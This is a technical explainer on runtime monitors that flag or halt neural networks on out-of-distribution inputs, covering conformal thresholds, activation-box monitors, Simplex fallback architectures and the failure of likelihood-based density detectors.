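# Monitors That Halt a Learned System Outside Its Training Experience

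## What the monitor does and how it is judged

A runtime monitor checks a learned system while it runs and can reject its output or stop it. The learned system is usually a neural network, a program whose behaviour comes from fitting many internal numbers to examples. Such networks are now used in cars, aircraft, clinics and chat services, where a wrong output can hurt someone, and testing before release covers only the situations the testers thought of. One family of monitors scores how far each new input departs from the training examples. If the score passes a threshold, the monitor halts the network or switches to a fallback, such as a simpler controller, a safe stop or a human.

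Networks tend to do well on data like their training data and worse elsewhere, so unfamiliarity can serve as a proxy for error. The proxy is imperfect, and much of the argument over these monitors is about how well it predicts error.

### Confident answers to strange inputs

Training adjusts a network until its outputs match the labels on the training examples, but it doesn't directly constrain the outputs for other inputs. Hodge, Paterson and Habli's *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025), a review for safety engineers, gives the example of a traffic-sign reader in a car built for the European market. Suppose the system can output only 40 types of European sign. It will then classify a Chinese sign as one of those 40.

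The confidence attached to that output is not much help either. The last layer of a classifier produces one raw value per class, and the softmax function turns these into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each value and dividing by the total. The exponential grows so fast that a modest lead in the raw values becomes a high probability. For example, raw values of 5, 2 and 1 give the first class 94%. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) reports that a network trained on handwritten digits had an average confidence of 91% on random noise and 86% on real digits that it misread. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes the same behaviour in speech recognition, where a system trained on clean recordings does very poorly on noisy ones and is often highly confident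 in its errors.

Hendrycks and Gimpel also found that a network's confidence on unfamiliar inputs and inputs it got wrong, though far too high, still tended to be lower than its confidence on inputs it got right. A monitor only needs to rank inputs by how suspicious they are, and confidence does this tolerably well even though it is misleading as a probability.

### Score, threshold, alarm, fallback

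A monitor assigns each input x a single score s(x), and a higher score means the input is less familiar. One of the simplest scores is one minus the softmax confidence. The monitor raises an alarm when s(x) is at or above a threshold λ, which is how the tutorial *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) describes the task.

An engineer would ideally choose λ by comparing the scores of good and bad inputs, but usually has only good ones, because nobody foresaw the bad inputs that matter most. Engineers therefore commonly keep some familiar images out of training, score them, and set λ at a high quantile of those scores, such as the 99% quantile, which is the value that 99% of the scores fall below.

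A counting argument shows why this works. Suppose a new image comes from the same source as 999 held-out images. If it is exchangeable with them, meaning that every ordering of the thousand images is equally likely, then its score is equally likely to take any of the thousand places in the ranking (leaving ties aside). If λ is the 990th smallest held-out score and the monitor raises an alarm for anything higher, the new image triggers an alarm only when its score is among the top ten. The chance of that is 10 in 1,000, or 1%. In general, for n held-out scores and a target false-alarm rate α, λ is the k-th smallest score, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up. The chance of a false alarm is then at most α, and falls short of α by less than 1/(n + 1).

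With fewer than 99 held-out images, no threshold taken from them can guarantee a false-alarm rate of at most 1%. The 1% is also an average over all the held-out sets the engineer might have drawn; with 999 images, the rate for one particular set is usually between 0.5% and 1.7%. And the rate is per input, so a drive past 200 signs produces two false alarms on average. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026), which concerns robots that act on images and instructions, avoids this last problem by ranking the highest score from each whole run, so that α limits the share of good runs with any false alarm.

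The chosen false alarm rate can be relied on only if new images come from the same source as the held-out ones. Suppose the held-out scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the threshold is set at their 99% quantile, 2.33. If dimmer autumn light then raises the scores of signs that the network still reads correctly by one standard deviation, the same threshold gives a false alarm rate of 9% instead of 1%. A shift of two standard deviations raises it to 37%.

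*ConformalGuard* (2026), a paper on screening emails, gives a general upper bound of α + ε on the false alarm rate after a shift, where ε is the total variation distance between the old and new legitimate inputs (the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one event). The bound is loose, allowing 39% for the shift of one standard deviation when the actual rate is 9%, and nobody knows ε in advance. Real shifts can be large. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) set cut-offs at a 1% quantile for each of four image properties, and their monitor rejected about 19% of test images showing new runways.

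Even without drift, consecutive measurements from a moving machine resemble one another, which breaks exchangeability. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) acknowledges this problem in its own robot monitor, and adds that hardware wear, sensor drift and changes in operator behavior mean the guarantee does not strictly hold in deployment.

A monitor can hold its alarm rate at 1%, however the inputs change, by raising its threshold λ a little after each alarm and lowering it while there are no alarms. *The Price of Self-Calibration* (2026) shows that this adjustment lets slowly growing faults go undetected. Such a fault looks like harmless drift, so the threshold rises along with it and the alarm rate stays at 1%.

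Another limit is that the quantile controls only false alarms. Because λ comes from good inputs alone, it can't be used to predict how many bad inputs will score above it.

When the monitor raises an alarm, the system switches to a fallback. The sign reader's fallback might be to discard the reading and take the speed limit from a map. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* suggests switching to a conservative policy or asking a human for information, though asking may not be an option when time is short. The designer also has to decide when the fallback ends. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes latched systems, which keep the backup in control until some release condition holds, from unlatched ones, which return control as soon as the system is back in a safe state.

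### Outside the rules, outside the data, or wrong

People use "outside its training experience" to mean at least three things, and a monitor that detects one of them well may detect the others poorly.

The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of written conditions under which a system is designed to work. For the sign reader, these might be European public roads in daylight. A monitor can check these conditions with a satellite position and a light sensor, without looking inside the network.

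An input is in-distribution if it comes from the same distribution as the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it does not. This depends on the data the developers collected, not on how well the network learned from it.

The model scope is the set of inputs on which a given model is correct. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, write it as {x : f(x) = Ω(x)}, where f(x) is the model's output and Ω(x) is the true answer. Retraining the network changes its scope, even if the ODD and the training data stay the same. A monitor cannot check the scope directly because that would require the true answer, and if the true answer were available, the network would not be needed.

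The table gives ten inputs to the sign reader, with invented scores from an imaginary monitor.

| Input | Inside the ODD? | Like the training data? | Read correctly? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese sign, on a road in China | no | no | no | 0.95 |
| 50 km/h sign half covered in snow | yes | no | yes | 0.90 |
| Rare low-flying-aircraft sign, in very few training images | yes | no | no | 0.80 |
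| Stop sign blurred by a loose camera mount | yes | no | no | 0.70 |
| Stop sign at dusk, a common scene in the training data | no | yes | yes | 0.60 |
| Faded give-way sign | yes | yes | yes | 0.40 |
| Ordinary 80 km/h sign, read as 60 | yes | yes | no | 0.30 |
| 30 km/h sign | yes | yes | yes | 0.25 |
| Stop sign | yes | yes | yes | 0.20 |
| 50 km/h sign | yes | yes | yes | 0.10 |

The snow-covered sign is unfamiliar but harmless. Dario and colleagues call such cases "ML generalisation", and halting for them interrupts service without preventing any error. The misread 80 is familiar but wrong, which they call an in-distribution error, and even a perfect monitor of familiarity will let it through. Such errors occur even on training examples. One image classifier that Guérin and colleagues used misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images. The dusk sign shows that the written conditions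 and the data can also disagree, since developers may train on scenes that the ODD excludes.

Of the three ideas, OOD has the vaguest boundary. Guérin and colleagues brightened a set of small photographs in steps, and a classifier's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, then to 55% and 38%. The definition of OOD doesn't settle whether the images at the first step, where accuracy was 80%, are already out-of-distribution. They also cite a result that in high-dimensional spaces such as images, even ordinary test data almost never lies geometrically between training points, so strictly speaking only the training images are indisputably in-distribution. By convention, researchers treat the test images that came with the training data as in-distribution and make an OOD set in one of three ways: with classes the network never learned, with changed conditions such as fog or sensor noise (covariate shift),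 or with images deliberately altered to cause errors.

Researchers also use different terms for the same failure. When a network fails to learn a sign that was in the data, Hodge and colleagues call the sign OOD with respect to the model, while Guérin and colleagues would call it out-of-model-scope. The second term is clearer because the sign is not unusual and the fault lies in the learning.

A detector's score also may not measure what these definitions describe. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues that many detectors test whether an input produces atypical values inside the network or an unconfident prediction. Neither is the same as coming from another distribution, and the paper shows that this mismatch causes errors that no tuning can remove. Dario and colleagues respond by reserving "OOD monitor" for devices that look only at the input and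 calling anything that reads the network's inner layers or outputs a monitor of model scope. The distinction is tidy, but most of the literature still calls both kinds OOD detectors.

### Measuring the alarm

Suppose the monitor should reject an input whenever the network misreads the sign, which happens for four of the ten inputs. With a threshold of 0.65, the monitor rejects the four inputs with the highest scores. Three of these are misreadings, so its recall, the share of inputs it should reject that it does reject, is 3 out of 4, or 75%. It also rejects one of the six correct readings, the snow-covered sign, so its false alarm rate is 1 in 6, or about 17%.

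Both figures depend on the threshold, but AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not. It is the probability that a random bad input scores higher than a random good one. The table has 4 bad inputs and 6 good ones, which makes 24 pairs. The Chinese sign outscores all six good inputs, the rare sign and the blurred sign outscore five each, and the misread 80 outscores three. The bad input therefore scores higher in 19 of the 24 pairs, giving an AUROC of 0.79, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

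An AUROC of 0.79 can mislead as a safety figure because it sounds respectable but doesn't show how many false alarms come with catching nearly every misreading. Suppose the car's makers require the monitor to catch at least 95% of misreadings. The table has only four, so it must catch them all. The threshold then has to drop to 0.30 to include the misread 80, which also flags three of the six correct readings. The false alarm rate at 95% recall is therefore 50%. Papers often abbreviate this measure to FPR95, but many of them treat familiar inputs as the class to detect. FPR95 then means the share of unfamiliar inputs that get through when the monitor accepts 95% of familiar ones. Hendrycks and Gimpel warned early on that authors must state which class is positive when they report measures that depend on how common each class is.

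The share of alarms that are justified also depends on how common errors are. In the table, 40% of readings are wrong and three in four alarms are justified. Suppose the same monitor, with the same 75% recall and about 17% false alarm rate, is used on a road where the reader gets one sign in a hundred wrong. Over 10,000 signs, it catches 75 of the 100 errors and rejects 1,650 correct readings, or 22 false alarms for every error caught. AUROC is the same in both settings.

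Dario and colleagues therefore measure three quantities as shares of all inputs. Safety gain is the share where the network made an error and the monitor caught it, residual hazard is the share where the monitor missed the error, and availability cost is the share where the monitor rejected a correct output. In the table, with the threshold at 0.65, these are 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1. Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the network's own error rate, so we can see from them how much of that error the monitor removes.

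The definition of a bad input matters as much as the choice of measure. If a bad input is one unlike the training data, the four bad inputs have the four highest of the same ten scores, so recall is 100%, the false alarm rate is zero and AUROC is 1. But the misread 80 no longer counts as a bad input. For this reason, *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a study of how to choose thresholds, grades monitors on misclassification, whether or not the input was familiar.

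### Origins, and a different kind of safeguard

In *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation*, Bishop (1994) observed that industry was slow to adopt neural networks partly because it was hard to show that they would stay reliable in routine use. He identified novel inputs as an important source of error, proposed a numerical measure of novelty, and tried it on a network that monitored oil flow in pipelines. According to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), the phrase "out-of-distribution detection" dates from Hendrycks and Gimpel's 2016 paper.

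*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, from the same year, added this problem to the AI safety research agenda under the name "distributional change". A model is trained on one distribution and then used on another. The aim is for the model to often perform well on the new distribution, and to signal when it is performing badly. One of the paper's examples is a cleaning robot that learned that harsh materials are useful on factory floors and then uses them in an office.

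The practice of halting a system and handing over control has a separate origin in control engineering. In *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995) described the Simplex architecture, which they developed so that factories and defence systems could install new control software without putting the plant at risk. The new, complex controller runs the machine while a simple, trusted one stands by. The designers divide the plant's physical states into operational states, mishap states in which damage occurs, and hazardous states in between. Leaving the operational states triggers the safety device. In a demonstration, they balanced an inverted pendulum and invited the audience to put bugs into the controller, and they reported that performance could improve but not degrade.

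Sha later explained the principle in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, using sorting as an example. A fast, unverified program sorts a list, and the result is checked. If it is wrong or late, a slow program with a proof of correctness is used instead. A controller's command often can't be checked for correctness in this way, so Simplex checks the state that the command would lead to. It rejects the command if the machine might become unstable, and otherwise accepts it without proof that it is correct. Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated normal controller and a secondary one based on the control laws of the older 747.

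Simplex monitors for danger, whether or not the situation is familiar. Hobbs and colleagues illustrate the check with a car heading for a wall. At 100 miles per hour and two feet from the wall, the car has not crashed yet, but it can no longer avoid crashing. If the car can brake at a rate *a*, it is safe at speed *v* and distance *d* only while *v*² ≤ 2*ad*. With braking of 8 metres per second squared, a car travelling at 100 miles per hour needs about 125 metres to stop. The same rule applies on familiar and unfamiliar roads, and with any kind of controller. In a wholly novel scene, a familiarity monitor would raise the alarm, but this check would not intervene as long as the car had room to stop.

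In exchange, Simplex needs a physical model of the machine and a trustworthy measurement of its state. A physical model can't check whether a sign reads 80 or 60. And in a car that relies on cameras, the distance to the wall may itself be the output of a neural network, so that network's mistakes can make the safety check wrong too. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* describes a check that relies on a learned visual system to tell whether a route is clear, and warns that it may fail silently on data too unlike the training set. A familiarity monitor on the vision network can catch some of these mistakes, provided that the inputs that cause them also score as unfamiliar.

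## Bounding regions: boxes around a network's inner activations

A neural network consists of layers of neurons, and each neuron computes one number, its activation, from the numbers in the layer before. Activations in the last few layers tend to reflect high-level features, and they tend to be similar for images of the same class. A monitor can therefore record a late layer's activations during training, draw a boundary around them, and raise an alarm when a new input's activations fall outside it. *Outside the Box* (Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling, 2019) uses a simple boundary that stores only the smallest and largest recorded value of each neuron.

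### Building the box

After the network is trained, Henzinger and colleagues run the training images through it again and record the activations at a chosen layer for the images it classifies correctly. Within each class, they group similar activations into clusters with k-means, an algorithm that places a given number of centres and assigns each point to the nearest one. They keep adding clusters until one more would reduce the total squared distance to the centres by less than a set fraction, τ. For each cluster, they store the minimum and maximum activation of every neuron. These bounds form a box with one dimension per neuron, so two neurons give a rectangle.

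At run time, the network predicts a class. The monitor accepts the prediction if the activations lie inside at least one of that class's boxes, and otherwise rejects it.

The paper's worked example has a layer of two neurons. Five training inputs of one class give the pairs (0.02, 0.33), (0.04, 0.30), (0, 0.27), (0, 0.30) and (0, 0.39). If they form a single cluster, the box is [0, 0.04] by [0.27, 0.39]. Suppose the network assigns two new inputs to this class. The first produces (0.03, 0.35). Both numbers are within bounds, so the monitor accepts it, even though no training input gave that pair. The second produces (0.03, 0.45). The monitor rejects an input if either number is out of bounds, so it rejects this one because 0.45 is above 0.39.

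Every input used to build a box lies inside it, so the monitor never rejects a training input that the network classified correctly. It may reject misclassified training inputs, because they are not used to build the boxes. The paper makes a stronger claim about converged boxes, which no further input from the known classes could enlarge. With these boxes, the monitor accepts every correct prediction, and a rejection shows that the input does not belong to the predicted class. But no finite set of examples can establish that a box has converged.

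Neither statement covers the inputs that the monitor accepts. A point inside a box may still come from a novel input, and the paper suggests running a second kind of detector in parallel to catch such cases.

### Tests on digits, clothes and road signs

Henzinger and colleagues created novel inputs by training each network on only the first k of a dataset's n classes and testing it on all n. They used datasets of handwritten digits (MNIST), small pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST), small photographs of animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10) and 43 types of German road sign (GTSRB). They counted an alarm as correct whenever the network's prediction was wrong, whether the input came from a novel class or was a misclassified example of a familiar one.

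They first compared the boxes with a threshold on softmax confidence, set at 0.9 or 0.99. The threshold did poorly when the network had been trained on only a few of the classes. For example, a network trained on three kinds of clothing tended to produce the same extreme probabilities for a fourth kind as for those three.

They also built boxes from the training and test images together, to imitate convergence. This necessarily eliminated the false alarms, but detection of novel inputs often barely changed. So the false alarms came from having too few examples, and more data could remove them with little loss of detection.

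The method takes little compute. On a laptop, clustering the activations of the 60,000 digit images took 159 seconds and building the boxes took 8. Checking 10,000 new images against boxes in four layers took 2 seconds, and on every dataset a check took less than a millisecond. A monitor that covers several layers accepts an input only if it passes the check at every layer, so extra layers can add alarms but not remove them. On the digits, most of the added alarms were correct. Extra layers helped most when the network had been trained on few digit classes. When it had been trained on many, the last hidden layer alone was good enough.

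The second comparison was with an older monitor by Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018), described in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, which records only whether each neuron is on (above zero) or off. Each image produces a pattern such as 0110, and the monitor rejects a prediction if the image's pattern never occurred among the correctly classified training images of the predicted class. The designer can also let a pattern pass if it differs from a stored one in at most one or two positions. The table gives their results on digits. The last column can be calculated from the two before it and the network's error rate of 1.19%.

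| Positions allowed to differ | Images rejected | Alarms that were real errors | Errors caught (recall) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.66% | 10.70% | 69% |
| 1 | 2.01% | 21.89% | 37% |
| 2 | 0.60% | 31.66% | 16% |

With a tolerance of two, the monitor raises very few alarms, and almost a third of them are justified, but it misses five out of six errors. On stop signs, a tolerance of three positions cut alarms from 32.92% of images to 4.58% and raised the justified share from 10% to 55%.

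Storing the patterns takes a lot of memory. When Henzinger and colleagues tried this monitor on a layer of 84 neurons, it used up their laptop's 8 gigabytes. A box needs only two numbers per neuron, no matter how many images were used to build it.

### Why familiar inputs fall outside

If a neuron has n training values inside its bounds, a new familiar value is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the ranking, as with the held-out scores used to set a threshold. It breaks a bound only if it is the smallest or the largest, which has a probability of 2/(n + 1), or 0.2% for n = 1,000.

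A box has bounds for every neuron, though, and one violation triggers the alarm. If the d neurons in the layer are independent, the input stays within all the bounds with probability (1 − 2/(n + 1))^d, so the false alarm rate is

1 − (1 − 2/(n + 1))^d.

For n = 1,000 and the 84 neurons mentioned above, this is about 15%. For n = 5,000 it is about 3%.

The formula overestimates the rate for two reasons. Real neurons are correlated, so one odd image tends to break several bounds at once. If all 84 neurons rose and fell together, the rate would be back at 0.2%. Many networks also replace negative activations with zero, so a neuron's recorded minimum is often exactly zero and nothing can fall below it. The formula still shows that wide layers need a lot of data. For the road signs, Henzinger and colleagues had fewer than 1,000 training images per class, too few for the boxes to stabilize, so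 they used coarser clusters there and made every box 10% larger.

Coarser clusters help because n counts the images in one cluster, not in the whole class. Suppose 1,000 images are split into ten clusters of 100. For 84 independent neurons, the formula gives a new point about an 81% chance of falling outside its cluster's box, compared with 15% for a single box around all 1,000 images. A neighbouring box may still cover the point.

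Enlarging the boxes can reduce false alarms. In a test with five known and five unknown digits, Henzinger and colleagues eliminated every false alarm by enlarging the boxes by a factor of 0.09. They chose that value from the results of the same test, so a new set of digits could still cause a few false alarms.

A uniform margin also doesn't reflect how each neuron responds to small changes in the input. *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, 2020) calculates a margin for each neuron from the network itself. For each training input, the method allows every perturbation up to a size Δ, either of the input or of an earlier layer, and passes intervals instead of single numbers through the network to bound how far each watched neuron could move. If a neuron computes 2x − y, for example, with x between 0.4 and 0.6 and y between 0.1 and 0.3, its value must lie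 between 0.5 and 1.1. The box encloses the intervals from all the training inputs, so the monitor never rejects an input that is within Δ of a training input in every coordinate.

Cheng tried this on a laboratory race track, with a network that turned camera images into waypoints for a vehicle. With ordinary bounds, the best monitor raised false alarms on 0.62% of images. Wider bounds reduced the rate to 0.125%, while the monitor detected darkness, a construction site and ice on the track about as often as before. Some other monitors raised no false alarms, but they hardly ever gave a warning. Cheng considers even a 1% false alarm rate unacceptable for driving. At ten frames a second, 1% would mean a false alarm every ten seconds on average, and 0.125% would mean one every 80 seconds.

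### Empty corners

A box can also accept new combinations of values that each fall within the training range, because the monitor checks each neuron separately. In the two-neuron example, the monitor accepts the pair (0.04, 0.39), which lies in a corner of the box, although no training input produced a pair close to it. When the second neuron reached 0.39, the first was at 0, and when the first reached 0.04, the second was only at 0.30.

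This gets much worse with more neurons, because a box over d neurons has 2^d corners. With 40 neurons there are about a trillion corners, and 60,000 training images can occupy at most 60,000 of them. Correlation between neurons reduces false alarms but makes this problem worse, because if two neurons always rise together, the corners where one is high and the other low stay empty.

Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Prioritizing Corners in OoD Detectors via Symbolic String Manipulation*, examined how networks behave in the empty corners of these boxes. They divided each neuron's range into segments, which turned every activation vector into a string of bits, and searched for corners whose strings differed from those of all the training data in several positions. They then drew ten points from each of 1,000 empty corners of a digit-reading network's box and fed them to the rest of the network,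 which gave high confidence to points from many of the corners.

Their remedy was to keep the box and retrain only the layers after the watched one, so that the network gives each digit a probability of about 10% for points in the box's empty corners. The box stays valid because the layers up to the watched one don't change. Test accuracy went from 98.8% to 98.84%, and a simple confidence check could now flag points in the corners. For future work, they propose replacing the box with several smaller ones that leave the corners out.

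It is less clear how often real images land in empty corners. Cheng, Wu and colleagues produced images that did by altering real ones. One altered "1" landed in a chosen corner, and the network classified it as a "4". When they defined the corners narrowly, they often had trouble finding any image that landed in them.

Other shapes can cut off corners directly. Henzinger and colleagues tried "octagons", which add bounds on combinations of each pair of neurons. In the example, the two activations never add up to more than 0.39 in training, while the corner pair adds up to 0.43, so a bound on the sum rejects it. But the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of neurons. On the digits, octagons in one layer took 121 seconds, compared with 2 seconds for boxes in four layers, and the boxes caught more errors with fewer false alarms. The boxes covered three more layers, so the comparison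 is better evidence of what each method achieves for its computing time than of which shape is better. Balls did badly because a ball has the same radius in every direction, while neurons have very different ranges. The Mahalanobis distance, which adjusts for correlations between neurons, deals with the same fault without using a box.

The usual way to reduce the empty space inside a box is to use several smaller boxes, each around a cluster of points. Wu, Falcone and Bensalem (2021), in *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes*, measure how much empty space this removes. They lay a grid over the single large box and count the cells that the smaller boxes touch. In their example, two boxes around five points touch 7 of the 25 cells, so they exclude 72% of the original box.

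They tested monitors on 10,000 digits and 10,000 pictures of clothing, using a network trained only on digits. Monitors at the output layer raised very few false alarms, consistent with the 0.3% that the formula predicts for ten neurons and about 6,000 images per digit. But they missed many of the clothing pictures unless the clusters were small, which in most cases meant τ below 0.1. If the clusters are too small, a box may hold a single training image, and the monitor then accepts few new images as familiar.

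Wu and colleagues also drew boxes around the activations of misclassified training images. If a new input falls in both a box of correct decisions and a box of wrong ones, the monitor labels it "uncertain". This method uses some evidence about errors, which the original method discards. However, it needs enough misclassified training images, and an accurate network produces few.

### Counting violations

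Small boxes leave less empty space but reject more familiar inputs, at least when a single violation triggers an alarm. Tolerating a few violations can reduce these false alarms. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)* (Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan, 2023) describes a hybrid of this kind by Hashemi and colleagues. It replaces each neuron's minimum and maximum with its mean plus or minus a multiple of its standard deviation, as one would for a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. It raises an alarm only when more than a set number of neurons are out of bounds.

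If a neuron's values are Gaussian, 0.27% of them lie more than three standard deviations from the mean. With bounds set there on 84 independent neurons, a monitor that tolerates no violations would reject about 20% of familiar inputs, while one that tolerates two would reject about 0.16%. But the second monitor would also accept an input on which two neurons were far outside their bounds. Real activations may not be Gaussian, so the tutorial recommends Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution but guarantees only that at most 11% of values lie beyond three standard deviations.

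The count of violations can also serve as a score. The original box monitor has no single threshold to vary, so Azeem, Grobelna and colleagues (2024), in *Monitizer*, could not include it when they compared monitors by AUROC. Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues (2026), in *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection*, count the violations for each box of the predicted class and take the lowest count. A variant adds up how far each value lies outside its bounds. They set the number of clusters to the square root of the number of training images in the class, so 5,000 images would give 70 boxes of about 71 images each. Under the original rule, boxes this small would reject a large share of familiar inputs. With a score, the designer can measure how many violations familiar inputs usually produce and set the threshold above that.

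Their best results on ImageNet-1K, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes, came from averaging the scores for all classes, weighted by the network's probabilities. With violation counts, the AUROC was 0.95 on far-OOD images, which hardly resemble the training data, but only 0.79 on near-OOD images, which resemble it closely. Plain softmax confidence scored 0.85 and 0.76, so the gain on near-OOD images was only 0.03.

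Monitoring more layers doesn't close the gap. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, adding three earlier layers to the last one raised the far-OOD AUROC from 0.83 to 0.90 but lowered the near-OOD AUROC from 0.80 to 0.77. Early layers respond to colours, edges and textures, and near-OOD photographs share most of these with the training data. For a car, a new type of sign in a familiar style would be harder to detect for the same reason.

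### A proof inside the box

A box can also support a mathematical proof about the network's output. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, independently arrived at the same kind of monitor while trying to verify a network developed by Audi that computes a car's next waypoint and orientation from camera images.

Verifying a network means proving that no input in a given set leads to a forbidden output. Using every possible image as the set doesn't work well, because the network is too large to analyse and the set includes textureless images that no road camera would record. Such images always turned up as counterexamples. Cheng, Huang and colleagues therefore cut the network at a late layer. They assume that the activations there stay within the bounds seen in training, and try to prove that the remaining layers produce no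 forbidden output from any point within those bounds. The monitor checks the assumption while the car drives.

In the two-neuron example, suppose the remaining layers subtract the first activation from the second, and a negative result is forbidden. The smallest result anywhere in the box is 0.27 − 0.04 = 0.23, so any input that would produce a negative result has activations outside the box and triggers the alarm.

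The proof also covers the box's empty corners, so a novel image whose activations fall in one still cannot cause a forbidden output. Familiarity no longer has to serve as a sign of correctness. But the guarantee covers only the forbidden outputs that someone has written down, and a permitted output can still be wrong.

Empty corners make the proof harder, because a harmless network may misbehave in a region no real image reaches. Cheng, Huang and colleagues found that minimums and maximums alone were often too loose, so in some cases they also recorded the range of the difference between neighbouring neurons' activations. In the example, the second activation exceeds the first by at least 0.26 in every training pair. Adding that bound cuts off the corner at (0.04, 0.27) and raises the guaranteed minimum from 0.23 to 0.26.

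For the Audi network, they proved it would never suggest steering to the far left when the road bends right. They could not prove it would never suggest driving straight on in that situation, and suspected the network itself was at fault. Both rules need a definition of "the road bends right", which is hard to write in terms of pixels, so they trained a small extra classifier to recognise such bends from the same late activations. The proof applies only where that classifier is correct.

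For some conditions they could not build a useful classifier. Their classifier for traffic in the neighbouring lanes did little better than chance. They attributed this to the network's late layers discarding information that it doesn't need for its output. As a result, they could not prove any rule about that traffic.

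## Density models: when unfamiliar images score as more likely

Unlike a box, a density model evaluates all the values of an input together. It fits a function p(x) to the training examples that is high where they are close together and low where they are sparse. A combination of values that never occurred in training should then get a low density, even if each value is ordinary on its own. The monitor uses −log p(x) as its score and halts the system when the score is too high. Bishop proposed this method in 1994. The method requires only examples of normal inputs, with no labels and no access to the network being monitored.

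The idea was long practical only for inputs with few dimensions, such as a handful of measured image properties, because nobody could fit a good density to whole images. By 2018, generative models, which learn to produce new images like the training ones, could do this, but the monitor then failed on cases that looked easy.

### House numbers in a model of animals and vehicles

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, tested three types of generative model. PixelCNN predicts each pixel value from the ones before it and multiplies the probabilities. A variational autoencoder (VAE) squeezes an image through a short code and gives only an approximate density. Glow, the model they studied most closely, is a normalizing flow. It uses an invertible function f to turn an image x into an equally long list of numbers z = f(x), and training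 adjusts f so that z follows a simple distribution, usually a standard Gaussian. The density of an image is then

log p(x) = log p(z) + log |det ∂f/∂x|,

where the last term corrects for how much f stretches or squeezes the space around x.

They trained Glow on the animals and vehicles of CIFAR-10, then scored new photographs from the same set and photographs of house numbers from SVHN. They also trained Glow on pictures of clothing, then scored new clothing pictures and handwritten digits. The table gives the average scores in bits per dimension, where a lower score means a higher density. Bits per dimension is −log₂ p(x) divided by the number of values in the image (32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 for a small colour photograph).

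| Glow trained on | Images scored | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | new CIFAR-10 photographs | 3.464 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | house numbers | 2.389 |
| clothing | new clothing | 2.958 |
| clothing | handwritten digits | 1.833 |
| house numbers | new house numbers | 2.057 |

The house numbers took over one bit per value less to encode than the photographs. Over 3,072 values, the difference is about 3,300 bits, so a typical house number had roughly 2^3300 times the density of a typical photograph. PixelCNN and the VAE also gave the house numbers higher densities. Averaging five Glow models didn't help, and the gap was there throughout training. Images of a single colour scored as even more likely, at 0.589 bits per value. The effect ran in only one direction, since a Glow model trained on house numbers correctly gave CIFAR-10 photographs a lower density. *WAIC,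 but Why?* (2018) reported the same failure with Glow at about the same time.

A monitor built on such a model does worse than chance. In *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019) measured an AUROC of 0.083 for house numbers with their own Glow model. At that AUROC, a threshold that rejects 1% of familiar photographs must let through more than 90% of house numbers.

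### Where samples lie

Density is probability per unit of volume, so a region can have a very high density and still contain almost no probability if it is small enough. This is common in spaces with many dimensions.

A standard Gaussian over 3,072 numbers, each with mean 0 and variance 1, has its highest density at the origin, where every number is zero. The squared distance of a sample from the origin is the sum of 3,072 squared numbers that average 1 each, so it is close to 3,072, and the distance itself is close to √3072, or about 55. The distance has a standard deviation of only about 0.7, so nearly every sample lies between 53 and 58 units from the origin. The density at the origin is e^1536 (about 10^667) times as high as at 55 units, but the region around it has so little volume that in practice no sample lands there. Halving the radius of a ball in 3,072 dimensions divides its volume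 by 2^3072, or about 10^925, and the higher density near the centre can't make up for that.

The thin shell at 55 units is the Gaussian's typical set, the points whose −log p(x) is close to the distribution's entropy, which is the average of −log p(x) over the whole distribution. In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019), most of the same researchers proposed that house numbers lie outside a CIFAR-10 model's typical set despite their high density, just as the origin does for the Gaussian. This would explain why the model never generates a house number. Similarly, an all-black image had the highest density of any input they tried on their clothing model, which never generated one.

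Their remedy is to raise the alarm for densities that are too high as well as too low. The test averages −log p(x) over a batch of new images and takes the absolute difference between that average and the average over the training images. To set the threshold, it computes this difference for many batches of the same size drawn from held-out familiar images and takes the 99% quantile. In the Gaussian example, a single sample's −log p(x) usually differs from the average by about 39, while the origin's differs by 1,536 and would trigger the alarm.

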